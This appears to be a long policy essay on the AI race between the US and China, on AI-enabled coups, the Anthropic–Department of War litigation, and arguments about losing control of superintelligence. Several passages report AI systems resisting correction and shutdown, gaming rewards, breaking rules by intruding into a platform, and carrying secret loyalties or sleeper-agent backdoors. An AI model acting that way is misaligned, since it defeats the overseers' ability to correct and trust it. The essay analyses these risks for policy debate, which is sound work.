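In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel argued that experts concentrate on military and economic competition and often miss how each country approaches the moral questions AI raises. He examined four: how armies fight, how much power a state has over its citizens, how far people may alter human genes, and who manages the risk of catastrophe. He thought Washington was doing badly on the question of state power. China had spent heavily on tools for authoritarian rule and had a large market for them at home and a growing one abroad, while democracies had no clear idea of what AI could do for democratic government. He saw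 a negligible chance of the two countries cooperating on this.

Drexel's reasons were partly strategic. He wrote that neither Sputnik nor the moon landing brought its country direct military or economic benefit, but that each changed how the world judged the political system behind it. He expected the same of AI, and said he was describing the moral stakes without taking a moral position. A reader who cares only about American influence could therefore accept most of the report. That reader would have no such reason to accept Amodei's argument about separate repressive blocs, which treats repression as a harm even when nobody's influence changes.

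In 2025 Drexel still wanted the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority" over China, alongside a democratic vision for AI. By June 2026 he had become more doubtful about what superiority could do. Drexel's *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which AI could come to carry a country's values:

- **Breakaway dominance:** one country gets so far ahead that its culture and institutions spread with its power, as Britain's did after the industrial revolution.
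- **Encoded values:** developers build values into the technology, and the values travel with it. Chinese regulations, for example, require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values".
- **Emergent control regimes:** rivals gradually agree on rules, as Washington and Moscow did for nuclear weapons.

Drexel thinks all three may play a part, but that Washington focuses far too much on dominance. He doubts that either country can get far enough ahead for long enough to dominate, since Chinese developers trail American ones by only months. Many of the people who built the atomic bomb expected a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly ended after four years. He also argues that a lead would not spread American values by itself. American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control, and the Chinese government turned it into a tool for censorship and surveillance with help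 from American companies. He fears that cheap authoritarian AI will spread around the world while slightly better American products do little for democracy.

One reason to doubt that a lead in AI would last has weakened. Drexel wrote that even many optimistic researchers were increasingly sceptical of a takeoff in which AI rapidly improves itself, but by September Amodei was reporting that self-improvement had begun across the industry. The argument from the internet does not depend on the speed of progress. America had an enormous lead in that technology too, but that lead did not make China's internet free. A defender of racing could answer that anyone could adopt the internet's protocols, whereas an American company can refuse to let a Chinese ministry use its best model. This difference is real but shrinks each time a Chinese developer distils an American model or releases a capable model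 for anyone to download. Keeping a model away from the Chinese police also does not give Chinese citizens any rights.

### Is repression an internal matter?

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the American magazine Current Affairs, objects to Amodei's division of countries by whether they are authoritarian. It calls authoritarianism "an internal characteristic of countries", one that describes how a government treats its own people rather than whether it endangers other countries. The article argues that foreign threats should be judged by a country's aggression, and that by this measure the United States is far more dangerous than China. It cites the Vietnam War, the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the seizure of Venezuela's president. Because Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China,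 the article argues that Americans have no reason to treat that repression as a threat to themselves.

This is a good objection to Amodei's quick inference from China's form of government to the danger of Chinese conquest, for which he offers little evidence. Democracies also start wars, and some autocracies leave other countries alone. Whether powerful autocracies tend to spread their form of government is a historical question, and he cites almost no history. The magazine's comparison is selective too, since it omits Taiwan, which Beijing has refused to rule out taking by force.

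But the objection does not answer the argument about separate blocs. Amodei thinks AI-enabled repression would be terrible for the people living under it, whether or not it reached anyone else. Calling repression "internal" identifies the victims but does not reduce the harm, and the magazine agrees that it would be disturbing. The objection does show that concern for Chinese citizens is not by itself a reason to arm against China, since an advocate of arming has to explain how American drones would make those citizens freer.

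An autocracy can also spread repression abroad without invading anyone. Anthropic says that Chinese surveillance technology has already helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent, and that the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to hack foreign companies and governments. Drexel adds that Chinese "smart cities" are spreading through poorer countries, along with surveillance systems designed for authoritarian control. The exports are stronger evidence against the objection than the hacking is, because democracies also spy on foreign governments, so hacking shows little about the effect of a country's regime. A government that buys a surveillance system can become harder to remove even if China never threatens it.

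Current Affairs also accuses Amodei of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive steps look to its rival like preparations for attack, and the rival arms in response. Beijing already showed signs of this when Amodei called in September for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, and it dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development while it still could. An effort to contain autocracy could then start the war that the military camp fears, and that war would not free anyone in China unless the Communist Party lost power as a result.

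Finally, the magazine doubts that the United States deserves to hold such power. Amodei's own list lends this doubt some support, because it ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party.

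## The case that the greater danger to free government is domestic

A country can build the most powerful AI in the world and still lose its free government, if the people who control that AI use it against their fellow citizens. People who consider this the greater danger think beating China would do nothing to prevent a takeover at home, even if they agree with everything Amodei writes about the Chinese Communist Party. Beating China might even make a takeover easier, since the winning country would contain the most useful tool ever built for seizing power.

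### Coups with few accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger step by step in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. They define an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the people whose help it would otherwise need. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots capable of replacing soldiers. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they describe three mechanisms that could work even in an established democracy.

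AI could threaten free government at home by replacing the people who could refuse orders. Amodei makes this point about an autocrat's policemen, and it applies equally to a president's. The danger can arise even if nobody is planning a coup when the machines are introduced. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a government to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots would carry out some illegal orders. As in Lasswell's garrison state, preparing for a foreign war creates the danger at home. In another scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. When officials resign in protest,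 AI does their jobs. Strikes after a coup would fail because AI could do the strikers' jobs too, and the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. A small amount may be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

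A second mechanism is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of its engineers with obedient AI could order that AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and a military would eventually buy models that had it. No other human would have to know. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Those experiments show that a developer can train in a hidden goal, but not that the goal would survive several generations of models and a military's tests.

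Forethought recommends that auditors check AI models, their training data and their training code for secret loyalties. It also says that AI systems that do research should refuse to insert such loyalties, and that a company's security should hold against its own senior executives, who normally direct the security team. But the auditors would have to find what an advanced AI had hidden, and they might not have an equally advanced AI to help them.

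The third mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Forethought estimates that a leading company could run one to ten billion copies of its AI by 2030 if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work every hour of the year, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. A few executives or officials with sole access to this workforce could design weapons without employing anyone who might expose them. They could also hack the army's robots, or take power more slowly by exploiting weak points in a constitution. Unlike the other two mechanisms, this one does not require the state to use AI in its own institutions, so keeping AI out of the army would not be enough to prevent it.

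Forethought recommends spreading both knowledge of advanced AI and access to it. Developers would share what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and they would give several independent groups access to the strongest systems. Legislatures as well as executives would hire people who understand the technology. Governments would avoid a single centralised AI project unless they needed one to reduce other risks. This advice conflicts with the military case. The Special Competitive Studies Project proposed an AGI cluster run by a general, which would restrict access to a chain of command that leads to one person.

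A larger lead over other countries would also make a coup more dangerous. Davidson and his co-authors point out that if one country became far stronger than all the others, whoever took it over could end up controlling the rest of the world. If the United States gained the lead that Aschenbrenner wants, the leaders of a coup in Washington would inherit it.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power, but replies that one person cannot remove all of them and that some leaders would never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. It also argues that leaders should agree on protections now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to take over. Forethought does not show how likely a coup is, and in each of its scenarios engineers, officials or judges could still refuse to cooperate. The danger therefore depends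 a good deal on whether automation replaces those people before they notice its purpose. Even without a coup, citizens could lose their leverage as machines gradually took over their work.

### If nobody could resist

A broader argument doesn't depend on any particular plot. It holds that liberal democracy survives because no single bad actor can do too much damage, and that superintelligence would end this protection even if it obeyed its owners perfectly. Suppose an American military research agency builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to take power. If the president sent troops to the data centres, the superintelligence would defeat them, and the agency could ignore an order from Congress to hand over control. Elections would continue only if whoever controlled the system allowed them. On this argument, it hardly matters whether China or the United States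 builds superintelligence first, because the default result in either case is a global dictatorship.

The argument has two exceptions. In one, AI improves slowly, many people control it at every stage, and no new generation is strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Companies are not working toward this. Their best models need enormous computing centres, and they profit by keeping control of those models. Giving everyone a copy would also help terrorists and create more chances for a badly trained system to escape control.

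In the other exception, the superintelligence itself protects democracy by refusing orders that violate civil liberties. A small group would still decide how to train it, so legislators would have to make the training public and open to audit before that group became too strong to regulate. The AI would also have to resist later attempts to change its purpose, or a future president could order its developers to remove the protection. But it would then resist its designers' corrections too, so they would have to get it right the first time. They might instead build a research AI that accepts correction and ask it to design the protector, but they would still need to trust that its design was right the first time.

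The head of a superintelligence programme could have a means of seizing power that J. Robert Oppenheimer lacked when he directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer did not try to rule with the bomb, but he could not have done so, because the aircraft and crews belonged to the army and a bomb cannot arrest a senator or run a tax office. A superintelligence in charge of robots could do both. A government would probably notice such a programme and take control of it before it could defeat an army. That would stop the head of the programme but leave the power with the president, so the same argument would apply to the president.

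A better objection is that there may never be just one superintelligence. If several companies and governments have systems of similar strength, a would-be dictator has to overcome all of them. However, anyone who accepts the dominance doctrine's claim that a small lead keeps growing cannot consistently make this objection. If a small lead keeps growing between countries, it should also keep growing between two companies in San Francisco, or between a company and its own government.

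Others conclude that the loss would not matter, because they see the rule of law as a remedy for rulers people can't trust and think a wise and benevolent superintelligence would make it unnecessary. But without the rule of law, citizens would have no way to find out whether the superintelligence was benevolent, or to remove it if it was not.

The sweeping argument establishes that everyone would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the strongest AI. Dictatorship would not necessarily follow, because the person in control might hand power back, as some generals have done. Yet in one old tradition of political thought, people who live at another's mercy are already unfree, even if that person never harms them.

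### Conquest and despotism as one problem

The political scientist Daniel Deudney builds a theory of security on that tradition. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection from two opposite conditions. In anarchy, no common authority restrains violence between armed groups. In hierarchy, a ruler holds too much power for anyone to restrain. International relations scholars usually study the first and constitutional lawyers the second, but Deudney treats both as forms of unrestrained violence. He calls the alternative "negarchy", an arrangement in which the parties restrain each other and none of them rules.

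Remedies for foreign attack often increase the danger of domestic tyranny, and the reverse is also true. Alexander Hamilton argued in the eighth *Federalist* paper, in 1787, that frequent war between separate American states would push them to accept standing armies and stronger executives, until they had given up their freedom for safety. Deudney sees the American union of that period as an attempt to avoid both dangers. It stopped the states from fighting each other, gave them a common defence, and divided power so that those who defended the states could not easily come to rule them.

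Technology determines how much restraint people need and over how large an area. When weapons could do serious harm only at short range, a city could be safe while the next valley was lawless. Nuclear weapons can destroy any country within an hour, so Deudney thinks the whole world now needs mutual restraint. He also considers them despotic, even in a democracy, because one person can decide within minutes to use them and the people who would be killed have no say.

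Deudney and a co-author extended the theory to superintelligence in 2024. The theory suits the subject because a government could use the same AI system to conquer other countries and to police its own people, which it could not do with a nuclear missile. A government concerned only with foreign threats would put its best AI researchers in one secret project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a divided AI industry leaves a 10 percent chance of foreign domination and a 2 percent chance of a domestic takeover, and that a single national project would cut the first to 5 percent but raise the second to 9 percent. The project would halve the danger from abroad, yet the total chance of losing free government would rise from 12 percent to 14 percent, assuming that the two disasters would not happen together. If the project raised the chance of a takeover to only 4 percent, the total would fall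 to 9 percent and the project would be worth having.

So republican security theory shows that a government has to judge a policy by its effect on both dangers, not that the domestic danger is greater. This is a criticism of the military camp and also of anyone who would divide control at home without considering what rivals will do. The theory's preferred solution is to divide control of AI within each country and make agreements that limit what countries can do to each other. The agreements need China's cooperation and a way to verify compliance. If either is missing, a government still has to choose between the two risks.

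### Anthropic and the Department of War

Both concerns arose in a contract negotiation in early 2026. The fullest account of the facts is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

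In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its reason for restricting autonomous warfare was practical. It said Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and a mistake could be grave. Its reason for restricting surveillance was partly political. Amodei had already described a gap in existing law, and a "lawful use" clause would not protect citizens where the law did not.

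Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January made "any lawful use" a required term in the Department's AI contracts. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

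Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

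Both sides said they were defending self-government. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Forethought's work gives this argument some support, because it lists the heads of AI companies among the most likely coup plotters. Michael also said in a court declaration that, according to Anthropic's leaders, the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction, and no general would want to depend on that call. Amodei replied that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He was asking to decline two kinds of work, which is less than a veto as long as other companies will do them.

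The Department's second reason was that it could not trust Anthropic's software. Michael feared that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, and he cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that operation was the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had since told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use. In court, the Department stopped relying on the idea that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in service, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a later version before delivering it.

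Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. Her evidence included a memorandum in which Michael complained that Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same restrictions had been in force for two years while the government praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret clearance. Lin stressed that the Department could still choose another vendor.

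In the other case, however, the appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. It weighed what it considered a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Department obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Yet the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so only the government's distrust of Anthropic set the company apart.

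On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The 2018 law in this case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas held that this requires no bad motive, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

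The two courts applied different laws, so they could differ over the definition without contradicting each other, but they do disagree about motive. Katsas's explanation is plausible for the exclusion he was reviewing, since any customer might drop a supplier that refuses an important term. It does not explain why Hegseth told military contractors to end even their unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's explanation is more convincing for that broader punishment.

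The dispute also exposed weaknesses in some of Forethought's safeguards. Forethought wants terms of service that forbid AI from helping with coups, preferably terms that a developer can enforce technically. Anthropic could not enforce its terms that way, and its refusal led the Department to look elsewhere. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against one disloyal company, but it also lets the government go around one company's objections. The appeals court's reasoning may be a larger problem for the hope that AI itself could protect democracy. Katsas held it against Anthropic that restrictions the company builds into Claude had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. A model that refused to help with unlawful surveillance could look like the same kind of risk to a Secretary who believed the surveillance was lawful. The Department may not have to buy such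 a model, even if developers can still build one.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Anthropic's products in its work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling against the other designation is separate, and further appeals could take years. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. Morse thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

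## Views that reject both rankings

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Forethought disagree about whom to fear, but most of their arguments assume that a person will decide what the most powerful AI does, whether a general, a party secretary, a president or the head of a company. Some critics think that nobody may be able to control such an AI, in which case who won would hardly matter. Others doubt that AI will change armies or governments suddenly enough for conquest or a coup to be the right model, or suspect that talk of a race mainly serves the people who spread it.

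### No country wins if it loses control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States runs three risks if it races China to superintelligence. It could lose, it could provoke a war, or one of the two countries could build an AI that nobody controls. Scholars of international relations know the first two risks from earlier arms races, but the third is new. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could become the world's first single ruler, but an AI that escaped control could take that place instead.

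Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. A system can also behave well in training for many different reasons. Developers can't easily tell which reason applies, so the system may behave differently once it is in use. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous without hating anyone, because gaining power and avoiding shutdown would help it achieve almost any goal. It would therefore have a reason to resist correction.

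Rendall and his co-authors argue that current systems knowingly break rules. They cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. This is good evidence of rule-breaking, but it does not show that an AI could hold out against people determined to stop it. They rely on expert opinion to judge how likely that is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

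The critics also have to show that racing makes loss of control more likely, because a danger that is equally large under every policy gives a government no reason to prefer one over another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of AI, or use its help, before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is too dangerous to build or release, and those tests are of little use to a developer that can't risk falling behind by stopping.

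People who want to race reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, so slowing AI would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of alignment, the work of making AI act as its users or designers intend. But alignment would prevent only one of the five catastrophes on their list, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. Someone could still use obedient AI to seize power, or a country could start a war to stop a rival from getting it first. Repeated disruptions could bring down a society that had no time to recover between them. People could also hand over so many decisions to obedient systems that they gradually lost control. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of the five had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 23 percent, and solving alignment would lower it only to 19 percent. The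 real risks are probably not independent. But laws and treaties would have to deal with most of the list, and speeding up AI development doesn't speed up legislatures.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating if the assumptions used to justify it are true. The first assumption is that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive advantage over every other military, including those with nuclear weapons. The second is that states act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. They think the case for racing needs both, because racing wouldn't be worth the danger without a decisive advantage to gain, and if states didn't act as the second assumes, China would have no reason to race and the United States would have no competitor. They take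 no position on how likely loss of control is.

But if Chinese leaders understand that an American superintelligence could disarm them, they have a reason to attack the project before it is finished, as Hendrycks and colleagues also warn. China might hold off for one of three reasons. It might not understand the threat, which contradicts the second assumption. The United States might hide the project, though it would have to hide enormous data centres and their power supply. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because if Chinese spies could no longer keep China level by stealing the work, China would have more reason to attack.

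Even if the United States gets through that period without a war, its superintelligence can be decisive only if it arrives very quickly, since rivals could catch up or interfere if progress were slow. Control is most likely to fail when progress is fast, because researchers have to rely on methods they tested on much weaker systems. The assumption that superintelligence would be decisive therefore makes failure more likely, and it also makes failure worse, since an AI that could defeat any army could defeat the American one.

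Forethought warns that even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could end American democracy. Katzke and Futerman use that warning to argue against racing, because a project built quickly and secretly would leave the public little chance to prevent that outcome. A country that raced to protect its democracy could lose it even if it avoided war and kept control of its AI.

They also reject the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by starting from the advocates' view and changing the payoffs one step at a time. The numbers show what each outcome is worth to one country:

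| Assumptions | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing brings catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races, so the case for restraint depends on the last step. Even then, a country that is sure its rival will race scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't accept that such a country should race, because human extinction might be worse than domination by a rival. They also think no rival is certain to race whatever happens.

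The amount of trust required depends on the exact payoffs. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then in the last row holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so a country should hold back if p is above about 33 percent. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 4.9 instead of 3, the threshold would be about 91 percent. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs put it at about 11 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters, but the order is the same in all three cases. The trust dilemma therefore gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but the order of the payoffs doesn't determine how much they must trust each other first.

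Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational government would still build superintelligence. In their example, the US government is 90 percent confident that it could control the AI, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the US holds back. It would consider that a disaster whether or not China kept control. Building therefore carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, compared with 20 percent for holding back, so the US builds even though doing so risks everyone's lives.

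An agreement would have to bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent to change that decision. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could make such an agreement work, because a superintelligence project would need very large data centres and would look different from most civilian AI. The claim that it would look different is harder to believe in late 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence sell the models they build on the way to it. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

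### What the military and regime camps can answer

Aschenbrenner treats loss of control as a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead can stop and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Another president might use a lead differently, but the danger of a Chinese attack would remain.

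That danger may be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suppose. Rendall and colleagues think many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an apparently harmless data centre. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so a rival's visible intelligence explosion might change leaders' minds. But leaders who don't believe in superintelligence also won't fear losing control of it, so they will have one less reason for restraint.

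The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Anyone who agrees with him should put loss of control first. Someone who puts free government first can answer that survival is not all that matters. For a person who considers permanent totalitarianism 80 percent as bad as extinction, an agreement that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent totalitarianism by two would do more harm than good.

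The loss-of-control argument undermines the belief that a country would be safe if it built superintelligence first. It does not weaken the military camp's fear of a rival that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, a fear that Katzke and Futerman take for granted. It also does not weaken the case about repression, since police can use AI far short of superintelligence to watch people.

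### Institutions and the pace of change

Other critics think that powerful AI will change society a great deal, but only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions about AI by two questions: whether AI can transform society, and whether anything slows the path from a capable model to that transformation. According to the paper, many heads of AI companies answer yes to the first question and neglect the second, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology itself. People at the other extreme, it argues, treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and his co-authors answer yes to both questions, and they founded a research organisation, STABL, to study the implications.

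Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing itself could also become faster. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, uses a sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic to show why caution can be sensible. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed staff with false alerts.

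If this reasoning holds for war and politics, sudden conquest and sudden tyranny are both less likely. An army would have to buy, test and learn to use new weapons. A president who wanted to rule through AI would have to install it in offices whose staff might object. Rivals and citizens would have time to respond, which is why Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further and deny that AGI promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, an autocrat would still need officials, and some of them could refuse orders.

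But these obstacles slow some organizations more than others. A hospital has to give up a tool that produces too many false alerts, while a secret police force can keep one if it is willing to arrest innocent people. Regulation, professional standards and political opposition are also weaker in an autocracy. The argument is therefore more reassuring about a sudden coup in an established democracy than about worse repression in a country that is already autocratic.

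The military camp's best answer is that AI will replace the people who cause the delays. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI couldn't do any job a person can, including managing other AIs. Theahura's reasoning is that developers can pay people to record their work and then train models on the recordings. This deals with delays caused by a shortage of skill, but it would not shorten a trial that has to wait to see whether patients recover, or make a legislature vote.

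Rapid self-improvement is a more serious challenge. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. According to Amodei, recursive self-improvement had begun by September. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved quickly, and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, so this finding may soon be out of date.

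If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a few months' lead in AI models is unlikely to let a country disarm its rivals, but the Pentagon's simpler argument for having better weapons than China still holds. It may even become more urgent, because a country could gain an advantage by adopting AI faster, even without the best model, as Jeffrey Ding argues from the history of earlier technologies. AI could also still threaten free government, but more slowly. A president could replace officials with obedient AI over ten years instead of one, and each step might look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

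### Who gains from talk of a race

President Trump said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", according to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026). Another group of critics asks who benefits when governments believe this. The most detailed answer is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. The article draws on research by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others.

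One of its examples is OpenAI's Sam Altman, who reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. The software companies Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they asked for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large defence contracts.

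Other companies used China to argue against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset that wins American AI companies the support of governments.

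This is good evidence that companies used the story and often got what they wanted, but weaker evidence that the story was the reason, since the Pentagon might have spent more on AI anyway as the technology improved. Transformer has a stronger case on chip exports. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and Jason Matheny, a member of the commission, was among the officials who helped create the October 2022 controls. But those controls cost American chip companies sales, so this looks more like conviction than profit-seeking. Companies also use the same goal of winning to argue for opposite policies: the chip maker Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China. Transformer grants that some advocates are sincere, and discloses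 that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for two of the research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

Whether China is racing is a separate question from who benefits if Americans think it is. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence about investment shows that China is racing to build AGI. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer adds that China's main AI plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that Beijing has not concentrated its computing power in a single project. Public evidence could miss a secret project, though such a project would be hard to hide if Katzke and Futerman are right about data centres.

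Ó hÉigeartaigh also fears that the story could become true. In a trust dilemma, each American speech about dominance gives Chinese leaders less reason to expect American restraint, and eventually they may decide to race. Werner gave an early version of this warning in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024), but still believes that AI is too powerful to let a rival lead. There is some evidence that the talk has done harm. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Opponents of racing can cause the same problem when they warn that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, because this also gives Beijing a reason to want superintelligence.

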